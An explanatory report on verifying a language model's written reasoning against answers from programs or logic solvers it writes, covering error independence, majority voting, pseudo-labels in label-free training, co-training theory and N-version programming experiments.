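# Checking a language model's written answers against answers computed by its programs

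## Answering the same question in words and in code

A large language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. It can answer a question of arithmetic or logic by reasoning in ordinary sentences, or by writing a program or a set of logical formulas that other software runs to get the answer. If the two answers match, that is some evidence that they are right, even when nobody knows the correct answer beforehand. Researchers use such comparisons to decide which answers to accept and, more recently, which answers to reward when they train a model further.

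Agreement between the two answers is stronger evidence that they are correct when the answers are more independent. Two bookkeepers who add up the same receipts will rarely make the same arithmetic mistake, but if the client gave them both a wrong receipt, their totals will match and both will be wrong. Similarly, the same language model reads the question whether it answers in words or in code, so if it misreads the question the same way both times, the answers can match and both be wrong.

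### Three formats

Suppose Ana earns $40,000 in her first year and gets a $2,000 raise at the end of every year. How much does she earn in total over three years?

A written solution might run like this:

> Ana earns $40,000 in the first year. After the first raise she earns $42,000 in the second year, and after the next raise $44,000 in the third. 40,000 + 42,000 + 44,000 = 126,000. The answer is $126,000.

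The usual name for this is chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) showed that it works on a broad range of tasks without further training. The user puts a few worked examples before the question, and the model imitates their step-by-step manner. Recent reasoning models write out such steps without examples. The model uses no calculator. It produces the total of 126,000 the same way it produces the words around it, as a likely continuation of the text so far.

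For a program solution, the model writes code and stops there:

```
salary = 40000
yearly_raise = 2000
total = 0
for year in range(3):
    total = total + salary
    salary = salary + yearly_raise
print(total)
```

A Python interpreter, the software that runs Python code, then carries out these lines in order. On each of three passes through the loop, it adds the current salary to the total and then raises the salary. Finally, it prints 126000, which is the answer.

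Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, and Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, proposed this independently in November 2022. Both groups had noticed that models often set up a problem correctly but got the arithmetic wrong. Chen and colleagues point out that a model with a 90% chance of getting each addition right would get fifty in a row right less than 1% of the time. In code, fifty additions take a loop of two or three lines, which the interpreter runs without mistakes.

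The remaining format uses a formal solver, which is software that derives conclusions from logical formulas by fixed rules. Here the model only states what the question states:

```
first  = 40000
second = first + 2000
third  = second + 2000
total  = first + second + third
solve for: total
```

This looks like another program, but the lines are equations that must all hold at once, and their order does not matter. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *SatLM*, passed formulas of this kind to Z3, a solver from Microsoft. If Φ stands for the formulas, V for the variables in them and Q for the quantity the question asks about, the solver has to find a value a for which

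$$\forall V.\ (\Phi \Rightarrow Q = a)$$

This means that the quantity equals a whenever all the formulas are true. Reversing the question shows how this differs from an ordinary program. Suppose Ana earned $126,000 over three years and the question asks for her first salary. To write an ordinary program, the model must first work out that it should subtract $6,000 from the total and divide by three. For the solver, it writes the same equations as before, with the total filled in and the first salary left unknown, and Z3 finds the $40,000.

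Questions of pure logic go to a different kind of solver, a theorem prover. In *LINC*, Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023) had models translate sentences into first-order logic, a notation for statements such as "every employee gets a raise", and passed the result to a prover called Prover9. As Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) explain in *Logic-LM*, Prover9 rewrites the formulas in a standard form and then repeatedly applies a single rule of inference, resolution, to determine whether the conclusion follows. From "every employee gets a raise" and "Ana is an employee", it derives that Ana gets a raise. Without the second premise, it can neither prove nor refute the conclusion, so the verdict is "uncertain".

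### Reading, planning and computing

Ye and colleagues divide problem solving into three parts: parsing (reading the question), planning (working out which steps lead to the answer) and execution (carrying out the steps). The formats differ in how much of this work the model leaves to other software.

| Format | Reading | Planning | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written solution | model | model | model |
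| Program solution | model | model | interpreter |
| Formal solver | model | solver | solver |

Gao and colleagues call the interpreter's work "correct by construction, given the right program", so the guarantee holds only if the model writes the right program. Pan and colleagues likewise say that a solver's reasoning is faithful as long as the formulas state the problem correctly.

The language models of 2022 solved math problems much more accurately when they wrote programs and an interpreter did the computing. Gao and colleagues tested Codex, an OpenAI model for code, on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. It solved 65.6% of them through written solutions and 72.0% through programs. When the group replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits, accuracy fell to 23.1% with written solutions but only to 61.2% with programs. The group then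 compared the written reasoning for 25 questions before and after the change. In 16 of them the sentences stayed almost the same, so the model was still following its old plan and getting the arithmetic wrong. In the other nine, the large numbers may have disturbed the reasoning as well. Python adds seven-digit numbers as exactly as small ones, so the drop of about eleven points with programs must come from worse programs or from questions that stopped making sense with the new numbers.

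The same group also tested the effect of writing code separately from the effect of running it. They had Codex write the program and then state the output itself, without an interpreter. Its score on GSM8K dropped from 72.0% to 23.2%, so writing in Python does little for accuracy unless the program is run.

The interpreter has no influence on what the program is about. Chen and colleagues showed this indirectly by replacing meaningful variable names (such as `yearly_raise` in the program above) with a, b and c. The names make no difference to Python, but they evidently affect the model, whose score on GSM8K fell from 71.6% to 60.2%. Both the code and a written solution draw on the model's understanding of the question as language.

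Most of the errors that remain when an interpreter runs the program are also made before it runs, so the interpreter can't prevent them. Chen and colleagues examined 198 failed program solutions from TAT-QA, a set of questions about financial tables and the text around them. In 47% of the cases, the logic was right but the program used the wrong values, such as a figure unrelated to the question. In 33% only the logic was wrong, and in 15% both were wrong. They judged the remaining 5% to be correct after all. These categories don't correspond exactly to reading and planning, since wrong logic can come from a poor plan or a misunderstood question.

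### A slip and a misreading

Suppose the model reads Ana's question correctly, writes down 40,000, 42,000 and 44,000, and then adds them up to $116,000. This is a slip, meaning a mistake in deduction, arithmetic or coding that happens after the question was read correctly. The program prints 126000, so at least one of the two answers is wrong, but the difference doesn't show which. Programs contain slips too. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical one for each format: a written solution that has 53 − 35 = 8, and a program that divides two numbers when it should take the remainder. Two such different mistakes are unlikely to produce the same wrong number.

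Now suppose that the model overlooks the word "every" and takes the raise as a single one. The written solution says that Ana earns $40,000 in the first year and $42,000 in each of the two years after that, $124,000 in total. The program is just as tidy:

```
first_year = 40000
later_years = first_year + 2000
print(first_year + 2 * later_years)
```

The program prints 124000. The error is a misreading that occurred before any solving began: a recurring salary increase was taken for a one-time increase. The words and the code both work correctly from that misreading, so their answers agree. Saparkhan and colleagues found this same confusion among the cases in which words and code arrived at the same wrong answer.

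A formal solver would catch slightly more misreadings. According to Ye and colleagues, Z3 can detect when formulas contradict each other or allow more than one answer, and a Python interpreter can do neither. If the model wrote no formula for Ana's third year, Z3 would find that the total could be any number. But the single raise gives consistent equations with exactly one solution, $124,000, so Z3 would not catch that misreading.

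*MathPrompter* (Imani et al., 2023), an early system built on agreement, has the same weakness. It replaces the numbers in a question with letters and asks the model for an algebraic formula and a Python function. It then tries several sets of random numbers in place of the letters, and trusts the pair only if both give the same results. With A for Ana's first salary and B for the raise, the correct formula for three years is 3A + 3B. With random numbers, a faulty formula is very unlikely to match a correct function by accident. But if the model assumes a single raise, both its formula and its function will compute 3A + 2B, and the results will always match.

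In 2022 a program was the more accurate way to answer many such questions, but that no longer holds in general. Saparkhan and colleagues tested five models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, on five sets of problems, and found that a single written solution was right 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 78.5% for a single program solution. The reason to ask for both today is that written solutions and programs contain different slips. It is much less clear whether their misreadings of the question also differ, and the value of cross-format agreement (words and executed code ending in the same final answer) depends largely on whether they do.

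### Answers without an answer key

Researchers normally measure accuracy on questions with known answers. In everyday use there is no answer key, and an expert would have to write one for new training questions. The most common substitute is to ask the same model the same question many times.

This is majority voting, which *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced under the name self-consistency. The model answers with some randomness switched on, so that its solutions vary, and the most frequent final answer wins. With N solutions whose final answers are a₁ to a_N, the vote picks

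$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_k = a)$$

where the symbol 𝟙 counts 1 for each solution that ends in a and 0 for every other. The idea behind it, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) puts it, is that several lines of reasoning can lead to the correct answer while wrong ones tend to scatter. For slips this works well. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a vote over 40 solutions raised Codex on GSM8K from 65.6% to 78.0% in words and from 72.0% to 80.4% in code. Misreadings do not have to scatter. If most of the solutions take Ana's raise as a single one, they all arrive at $124,000, and more sampling only makes the wrong majority look more solid.

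Training software can also use the winner of such a vote as a pseudo-label, which is an answer that the model's own procedure produced but that the software treats as if it came from an answer key. If 40 out of 64 solutions to Ana's question end in $126,000, then $126,000 is the pseudo-label, and the other 24 solutions count as wrong. This makes it possible to train on questions that have no answer key, but when the vote picks a wrong answer, the software treats that answer as correct.

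Reinforcement learning is the kind of training that most often uses pseudo-labels this way. The model produces a batch of complete solutions to a question, called rollouts. Each rollout receives a reward, and an update makes the rewarded kind more probable. Ordinarily the reward depends on whether the rollout's answer matches the known answer. In the version without labels, called test-time reinforcement learning, a rollout gets a reward of 1 if it ends in the majority answer and 0 otherwise. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when the majority is wrong. Every rollout that ends in $124,000 gets a reward, and the correct minority gets nothing. The update makes $124,000 more frequent, so it wins the next vote by a wider margin, and eventually the model may hardly ever produce the correct answer. This outcome,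 in which the reward rises while the model settles on a wrong answer, is a form of collapse.

Liao and colleagues also found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty. Pseudo-labels are therefore least reliable on the hard questions, where a model has the most left to learn. In their account, the trouble is that the model proposes the answers, votes on them and then learns from the vote, so they want evidence from outside this loop. Running code is an obvious candidate. A Python interpreter adds up Ana's salaries the same way however often the model has been rewarded for answering $116,000, although it still uses the salaries that the model wrote into the program.

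## How much agreement between two answers proves

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions twice, once with a written solution and once with a program it writes from the question alone. The written solutions are right on 800 questions and the programs on 700, and a program is equally likely to be right whether or not the written solution is right. Then the program is also right on 70% of the 800 questions with a correct written solution, or 560. Both answers are wrong on 30% of the other 200 questions, or 60. If two wrong answers match one time in ten, six of those 60 questions get the same wrong answer both times. The two answers therefore agree on 566 questions, and the shared answer is right on 560 of them, or 98.9%.

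Let p and q stand for the accuracy of the written solutions and the programs, and m for the chance that two wrong answers coincide. The probability that an agreed answer is right is then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)\,m}$$

With p = 0.8, q = 0.7 and m = 0.1, this is 0.56/0.566, the same 98.9%.

Much of the check's strength comes from a small m. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so m = 1, all 60 double errors pass as agreement, and the figure drops to 90.3%. Questions with numeric answers suit the check much better, because two unrelated errors are unlikely to give the same number. But m still depends on which errors are common. If a program for Ana's three-year salary runs its loop once too often, it prints 172000, and a written solution that counts a fourth year gets the same total.

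The value of agreement also depends on how accurate each format is. If both formats are right only half the time on yes/no questions, an agreed answer is also right only half the time, so agreement adds no evidence. If both are right on 20% of a set of hard numeric questions, with m still at 0.1, an agreed answer is right 38.5% of the time. That is nearly twice the accuracy of a single answer, but most agreed answers are still wrong.

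### Adding a shared misreading

Now suppose the model misreads 100 of the 1,000 questions the same way in both formats, for example by treating Ana's yearly raise as a one-time raise, and that each misreading changes the answer. Let s be the probability of such a misreading, here 0.1. The overall accuracies are still 80% and 70%, so evaluating either format alone would give the same result as before.

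All the correct answers must now come from the other 900 questions. On those, the written solutions are right 800 times (88.9%) and the programs 700 times (77.8%). If slips are still independent, both formats are right on about 622 questions and both are wrong on about 22, and on two of those 22 the wrong answers coincide. The 100 misread questions all produce agreement as well. The formats therefore agree on about 724 questions and are right on 622 of them, which is 85.9%. The general formula is

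$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{\dfrac{pq}{1-s}}{\dfrac{pq}{1-s} + s + \dfrac{(1-s-p)(1-s-q)\,m}{1-s}}$$

This procedure draws one pair of answers per question and discards the question if they differ. It could instead keep drawing new pairs until the two answers in a pair agree, so that every question gets an answer. Few of the agreed answers would then be wrong because of slips. On the 900 questions that the model reads correctly, the agreed answer is right 99.6% of the time, and over all 1,000 questions it is right 89.7% of the time. Without shared misreadings, accuracy over all 1,000 questions would be 98.9% with redrawing.

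| Chance that two wrong answers coincide | No shared misreading | 10% shared misreading, one pair per question | 10% shared misreading, new pairs until they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.9% | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| 1 in 10 | 98.9% | 85.9% | 89.7% |
| 1 in 3 (four options, wrong answers evenly spread) | 96.6% | 85.3% | 88.9% |
| Always (yes or no) | 90.3% | 83.6% | 86.9% |

More sampling cannot raise the accuracy among accepted answers above 1 − s, where s is the share of all questions that the model misreads. Here that limit is 90%. The misread questions always pass the check, with wrong answers. Let a be the share of all questions that the model reads correctly and that also pass. At best all of those have the right answer, so the accuracy is at most a/(a + s). This bound rises with a, and a is at most 1 − s, so the accuracy is also at most 1 − s. A majority vote over many samples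 in each format is right on nearly all of the 900 correctly read questions, which brings the accuracy close to 90%.

A stricter check can make the accepted answers less accurate. Suppose the procedure accepts an answer only if two written solutions and two programs all agree. If errors were independent, the accepted answers would almost always be correct. With the shared misreading, the stricter check rejects about 31% of the questions on which a single pair would have agreed on the correct answer, but none of the misread ones. Accuracy among the accepted answers therefore falls from 85.9% to 81.1%.

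The ceiling applies to misreadings the model makes every time. If it misreads the raise as a single one in only a third of its attempts, a vote can still correct the error. How much the ceiling matters therefore depends on how often a misreading persists across both samples and formats.

A high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show that the answers are right. In the example, the shared misreading raised agreement from 566 questions to 724 while making each agreed answer less trustworthy. Someone with an answer key for part of the questions could detect this. If two formats have accuracies of 80% and 70% and their errors are independent, they can agree on at most 620 questions in 1,000, even if they give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong, so agreement on 724 would show that the errors are not independent. Without a key, p and q are unknown, and the same 724 could mean that both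 formats are accurate.

### Two views of one example

Machine-learning researchers studied a similar problem long before models wrote programs. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) wanted software to recognise certain kinds of university web pages, such as course home pages. Labelling training examples by hand was expensive, while unlabelled pages were free. Each page came with two descriptions, or views: the words on the page and the words in other pages' links to it.

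Their method, co-training, starts with a few labelled pages and trains one classifier on each view. Each classifier then labels the new pages it is most confident about, both train on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats. Blum and Mitchell tested this on 1,051 pages from four computer science departments, with labels for only 12 of the training pages. When the two classifiers combined their predictions, they misclassified 11.1% of the test pages without co-training and 5.0% with it. The classifier that saw only the links hardly improved, with its error rate falling from 12.4% to 11.6%. Blum and Mitchell cautioned that they had tested only one data set and one category.

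The theory behind the method makes two assumptions. One is that each view is sufficient, meaning that either the page or the links would be enough to determine the correct label y. The other is conditional independence: once the label is known, one view carries no further information about the other. If x₁ and x₂ are the views,

$$P(x_1 \mid x_2) = P(x_1 \mid y)$$

Blum and Mitchell proved that, under these assumptions, a learner can start with a classifier only slightly better than chance on one view and use unlabelled examples to learn an accurate one, provided that the kind of rule needed on the other view can be learned from randomly mislabelled data. The first classifier's guesses serve as labels for training the second. Many of those labels are wrong, but conditional independence makes the errors random with respect to the second view, so a learning algorithm that tolerates random noise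 can average them out. If the wrong labels instead cluster on pages that also look alike in the second view, the second classifier learns to repeat the errors.

*PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, 2001) gives a bound on the error itself. According to the paper, if two rules, one for each view, largely agree on a large enough unlabelled sample, the rate at which they disagree is a good estimate of how often they are wrong. Someone comparing written and computed answers without an answer key would want almost exactly this. Their reasoning is that two conditionally independent views have only the label in common, so whatever the two rules share must have come through the label, and rules that agree a great deal must contain a great deal of information about it. However, agreement cannot show which label is which. If both rules called every course page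 "other" and every non-course page "course", they would agree perfectly, and a few labelled examples are needed to rule this out.

The bound assumes the same conditional independence, which Dasgupta and colleagues call "at best only approximately true in practice". Blum and Mitchell found the assumption somewhat plausible for web pages, since one person writes the page and another writes the link, but they added that the very strong conclusion of their own theorem could be read as a reason to doubt the assumption.

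When one language model supplies both the written solution and the program, the assumption of sufficiency causes little trouble, since the text of Ana's question contains everything that either format needs. Conditional independence fails, however, because the same model interprets the same text for both. Blum and Mitchell mention the extreme case in which the two views are always identical, and note that unlabelled examples may then teach nothing. Words and code are less alike than that, because slips in them can differ. But in the example with 10% shared misreadings, a program is wrong 30% of the time overall and 61% of the time when the written solution is wrong. The two answers may therefore agree only because they share a reading of the question, not because they are correct.

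One way to make two answers more independent is to get them from different models. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models before any further training. Exactly one model was right on 29–31% of the problems when the two came from different families, against 19–25% when the same model was used twice. Models from different families thus more often made mistakes that the other model did not, although the share also depends on how accurate each model is.

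### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Engineers have relied on agreement between separately written programs since the 1970s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently, all the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority's output. Because working out the correct output for each test by hand is expensive, some engineers also proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions on many inputs and treating the output as correct wherever they agreed. The expected benefit depends on how often versions fail together. If two versions fail independently, each once in a thousand runs, both will fail on the same input only once in a million runs.

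In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested this assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each write a small anti-missile program from the same specification. The program had to compute 241 true-or-false results from simulated radar data, and the last result was whether to launch an interceptor. The students knew that they had to work separately. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Each got a different set of tests, because a common set might have filtered out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another, thoroughly tested program. They counted a failure whenever any of the 241 results differed or the program crashed.

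Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If programs with these failure rates failed independently, two or more would be expected to fail on about 127 inputs. Two or more actually failed on 1,255, and on two of those inputs, eight programs failed. In the paper's statistical test, the difference was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

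About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180 degrees. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. Four other students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis. They do not think the specification was to blame, because an earlier project had already exposed its ambiguities. In this report's terms, the faults were slips made after a correct reading, and even these were far from independent.

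The result provoked a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the chief proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students. They argued that a class assignment with casual methods and little testing could not show what the technique achieves when teams follow a strict procedure. They also pointed to their own experiment with six programs in six languages, in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson answered around 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They also objected that the six-language experiment had never tested independence, and that counting identical faults is not enough, since different faults can make programs fail on the same input. A group at NASA that included one of the critics, John Kelly, tested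 independence on 20 programs from a more strictly managed project and also rejected it.

Mark Joseph, another of the critics, argued that two versions can mislead a voting system only if they produce similar errors, whereas Knight and Leveson had counted every joint failure. Their count makes sense for a system that must keep working, because it has no output without a majority. But Joseph is right for someone who only wants to know whether to trust an agreed answer, since two wrong answers that differ reveal an error and do no harm. Knight and Leveson measured how often both answers are wrong and left m aside. The distinction mattered little in this experiment. Recounting the votes separately for each of the 241 results gave the same outcome. Each result is either true or false, so two versions that get the same one wrong always agree.

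The launch program may also exaggerate the problem. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, explains that the program combines many conditions with a logical OR, which is true if any of them is true. A fault in one condition stays hidden while another condition is true, so faults in several versions become visible on the same inputs. This can make joint failures ten or even a hundred times as frequent as independence predicts, even if the programmers didn't think alike. Bishop calls the program something of a "worst case" in this respect. Stricter procedures helped, as the critics had predicted. In NASA's experiment, an average group of three voting programs still failed a quarter as often as a single program, while in a later, more carefully managed experiment such a group failed only about one-thirteenth as often. Common faults limited the gain in both experiments.

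In many other experiments that Bishop reviews, the main source of common faults was the specification, which corresponds to the question for a language model. Teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a version of a protection system for a nuclear reactor, and every fault found by running the programs against each other came from something the specification left out or left unclear. Five of these faults occurred in only one version, because the teams had interpreted the text differently, and two occurred in two versions. Comparing the outputs could therefore expose many of the misreadings, but this worked because three separate teams had interpreted the specification.

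Changing only the notation does much less to prevent shared faults. In the experiments that Bishop reviews, the choice of programming language had little effect on how many faults the versions shared. An earlier experiment by Kelly and Avizienis used specifications in three different notations, one of them English, but Knight and Leveson point out that one person wrote all three, "so independence was syntactic only". Similarly, when a model answers once in English and once in Python, both answers have the same author. Bishop warns that too much reliance on diverse programs can lead to "high conformity to the wrong specification", which also describes a written solution and a program that both give Ana a single raise.

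### Hard questions and different methods

Programs can fail together even if no two programmers think alike. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in 1985 that it is enough for some inputs to be harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. Two programmers who work independently will both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is

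$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term on the right is the joint failure rate if the two formats fail independently. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard, and otherwise it raises the joint failure rate. Suppose written solutions and programs each fail on 5% of the easy questions and 35% of the hard ones, and half of the questions are hard. Each format then fails on 20% of all questions. If the failures were independent, both formats would fail on 4% of questions, but they both fail on 6.25% because failures are concentrated in the hard half.

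Differences in question difficulty only slightly weaken the evidence from agreement between numeric answers. If two wrong answers coincide one time in ten, the probability that an agreed answer is right falls from 99.4% to 99.1%. On yes/no questions it falls from 94.1% to 91.4%. A hard question makes it more likely that both answers are wrong, but wrong numeric answers agree only if they have the same value. A shared misreading is much more damaging because it makes both answers wrong in the same way.

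In 1989, as Bishop reports, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller refined this theory for programs that come from different development methods. What is hard for one method need not be hard for another, so each method, A and B, gets its own θ. The probability that both fail is then

$$E[\theta_A \theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

The covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If the half of the questions that is hard to answer in words is easy to answer in code, and the other half is the reverse, each format still fails on 20% of the questions, but both fail on only 1.75%, compared with the 4% that independence would predict. Deliberately different methods can therefore, in principle, check each other better than independent ones.

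Words and code do differ in this way when it comes to calculation. The test by Gao and colleagues showed that arithmetic with large numbers is hard mainly when the model works in words, and a program that runs correctly is good evidence about the arithmetic. But if a sentence is easy to misunderstand, the model has to understand it before writing either a solution or a program. There is little reason to expect a covariance near zero for this step, let alone a negative one.

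## Comparing a written solution with a separately written program

The most direct check is to have the model write a separate program from the question alone, without seeing its written solution. If the model added up Ana's salaries wrongly in the written solution, that error cannot carry over into the program. If the question's wording is easy to misread, however, the model can still misread it both times.

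### Prompting, running and matching

Software sends the question to the model in two unconnected conversations. Saparkhan and colleagues used one prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning with the final answer in a marked box, and another that asks for Python code storing the final answer in a variable called `ans`. Both prompts start with the same few example questions, solved in words in the first prompt and in code in the second. The software then runs the program, reads `ans` and compares it with the contents of the box.

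The comparison must allow for the same answer appearing in different forms. A written solution may end in "7920 dollars" while the program returns 7920.0, and Saparkhan and colleagues counted such a pair as a match. The software therefore has to remove units, currency signs and thousands separators before comparing answers. Rounding also causes differences. In one of their worked examples, which asks for the value of 1.7 million stock units at $40.18 each, the written solution gives $68.3 million and the code computes 68.306. Fractions and percentages must also be converted to a common form, since one answer may be 1/3 or 12% and the other 0.3333333333 or 0.12.

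Accepting small differences solves the rounding problem, but the tolerance has to be tight. With a tolerance of 2%, the correct $126,000 for Ana's three years would match the $124,000 that results from treating her yearly raise as a one-time raise. Rounding the program's result to the same number of decimals as the written answer is safer, because it turns 68.306 into 68.3 but keeps Ana's two totals different. Matching too strictly usually only means drawing another sample, while matching too loosely treats two different answers as the same even though at least one must be wrong.

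Sometimes a program returns no answer. It may crash because the model misspelled a variable, or loop until the software stops it at a time limit. This should count as a third outcome, beside agreement and disagreement. A crash shows that the code is faulty, but it leaves no answer to compare with the written solution, so it is little evidence about whether that solution is correct. *ExeCRE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares several generated programs with each other to estimate which to trust. The system records crashes and timeouts as missing values and leaves them out of the agreement count. On math questions, if no program seems reliable enough, it falls back on the model's direct answer.

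For an agreement check, a crash is the least harmful way for a program to fail. In the earlier example without shared misreadings, written solutions were right on 800 of 1,000 questions and programs on 700. Suppose that 100 of the 300 faulty programs crash instead of printing a wrong number. Both formats then give a wrong answer on 40 questions instead of 60, and the wrong answers match by chance on four of them. An agreed answer is right 99.3% of the time, up from 98.9%. The software should still count the crashes. If eight of ten programs crash and the other two agree, the result looks unanimous when the crashes are ignored, but a question on which most programs crash is probably hard.

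### Models that run code while they reason

Many current models can call a Python interpreter in the middle of a written solution. If the model has Python add up Ana's salaries and copies the total into its text, the written solution contains no arithmetic of its own, and the check compares one program with another. The opposite can happen too. A reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 writes out its thoughts before it answers, even when the prompt asks for code. By the time it starts on the program, it may already have worked out the answer in words. In the extreme case the program is a single line:

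```
print(126000)
```

The interpreter then calculates nothing, and a match only means that two written solutions agree. Saparkhan and colleagues saw a milder form of this when testing their method on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several texts. The models tended to write their reasoning in program comments, which Python ignores.

It helps to turn the interpreter off while the model writes its solution in words, and to have the program prompt require the code to first define the numbers from the question as named inputs, as the prompt for financial questions in the same experiments does. Software can then change an input and run the program again. If Ana's first salary rises from 40000 to 50000 and the output is still 126000, the program contains a finished answer and no calculation. Dong and colleagues vary the numbers in generated programs in much the same way, but to see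 which programs behave alike. A program can pass this test and still follow, line by line, a plan that the model first made in words. Where the provider allows it, switching off the model's preliminary reasoning would prevent this but would probably reduce accuracy.

### Calling a stronger model when the formats disagree

An early use of agreement between written solutions and programs was to save money. In 2023, each token (a word or piece of a word) that GPT-4 produced cost 30 times as much as one from GPT-3.5. *Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thought Representations for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (Yue, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a cascade, in which GPT-3.5 answered every question first and GPT-4 was called only when GPT-3.5's answers did not agree well enough.

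They drew 20 answers per question from GPT-3.5, some in words and some in code, and tried two ways of deciding whether to accept an answer. In the first, the cascade accepts the most frequent answer if its share of all 20 reaches a threshold. A threshold between 0.5 and 0.6 usually gave the best balance of cost and accuracy. In the second, the cascade accepts an answer only if it is the most frequent one among both the written solutions and the programs. This method needs no threshold, but it leaves no way to adjust how much the cascade spends.

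On six sets of questions about mathematics, symbolic reasoning and cause and effect, the cascades that mixed words and code were right about 92.9% of the time. GPT-4 alone, voting over three written solutions, reached 93.1%, but the cascades cost 40% as much. A cascade that used words alone, with two sets of worked examples for variety, reached 92.4% at 57% of GPT-4's cost. Adding a second set of examples to the mixed cascades made no obvious difference. Yue and colleagues therefore learned more about GPT-3.5's uncertainty from changing the format than from changing the examples.

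A cascade can also fix some misreadings, since GPT-4 may interpret a question correctly when GPT-3.5 does not. But the cascade sends a question to GPT-4 only when GPT-3.5's answers disagree, so it misses any misreading that leads to the same answer in both formats.

### Voting across both formats

Saparkhan and colleagues tested whether a mix of written solutions and programs from the same model beats an equal total number of written solutions. They ran GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Mistral-Large, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-R1 on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks: GSM8K and SVAMP (simple word problems), MATH (high-school competition problems), FinQA (questions about financial reports) and TabMWP (questions about tables). Each model could produce up to 40 samples per question, either all in one format or 20 in each.

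They compared three rules for choosing an answer from the mixed samples:

- The joint vote adds up the votes from both formats and takes the most frequent answer.
- The maximum rule takes the answer with the most votes inside any one format.
- The agreement rule first considers only answers that occur in both formats, and among those takes the one with the most votes overall.

Suppose 12 of the 20 written solutions to Ana's question make the same addition error and end in $116,000, while five end in the correct $126,000. Six programs print 126000, none prints 116000, and no two of the remaining answers match. The joint vote picks the wrong answer by 12 votes to 11, and the maximum rule picks it by 12 to 6. The agreement rule picks $126,000, because it is the only answer that occurs in both formats. If nine programs instead of six had printed 126000, the joint vote would also have been right,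 by 14 to 12, but the maximum rule would still have been wrong.

The three rules were almost equally accurate. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, the maximum rule was right 85.7% of the time, the joint vote 85.6% and the agreement rule 85.5%. A vote over 40 written solutions reached 84.6%, and a vote over 40 programs 82.9%. The gain of 1.1 points over written solutions is about 140 more correct answers among 12,500. It was largest on MATH, where accuracy rose from 74.2% to 76.3%, and smallest on TabMWP, at 0.2 points. It was also smaller for better models, falling from 1.6 points for GPT-3.5 to 0.7 for Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-R1. The paper's tables give two figures for written-only voting with GPT-3.5, 75.6% and 73.8%, but the mixed vote is more accurate in both tables.

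Mixing the formats gave a higher average score than either format alone on every benchmark and for every model, but it did not give a higher score for every model on every benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 got 73.4% on FinQA with programs alone and 71.2% with the mix. If a model is much better at some kind of question in one format, the other format's votes can lower its score.

### Stopping at the first match

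Forty samples take a lot of computation, and most questions do not need that many, so the same group alternated between written solutions and programs and stopped once the evidence was strong enough. They generated the first solution in each format at temperature 0, where the model picks the most likely continuation at every step, and all later ones at temperature 0.7, which adds some randomness.

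To decide when to stop, the software keeps track of every answer so far. If the first program prints 126000, for example, the software counts how many of the t written solutions so far end in the same number. From this count, k, and t, it calculates the probability that stopping with this answer is "safe", meaning that the answer is correct or that the full set of 40 samples would also have given a wrong answer.

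The calculation uses three numbers for each model. The first, c, is the probability that an answer is safe before any comparison. The second, a₁, is the probability that a solution in the other format ends in the same answer. The third, a₂, is the probability that the answer is safe after one such match. Saparkhan and colleagues estimated all three from 100 training questions per benchmark, so this version of the method still needs an answer key for those questions.

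From the three numbers follow the chance of a match when the answer is safe, q₁, and when it is unsafe, q₀:

$$q_1 = \frac{a_1 a_2}{c}, \qquad q_0 = \frac{a_1(1-a_2)}{1-c}$$

Bayes' rule then gives the odds that the answer is safe:

$$\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})} = \frac{c}{1-c}\left(\frac{q_1}{q_0}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^{t-k}$$

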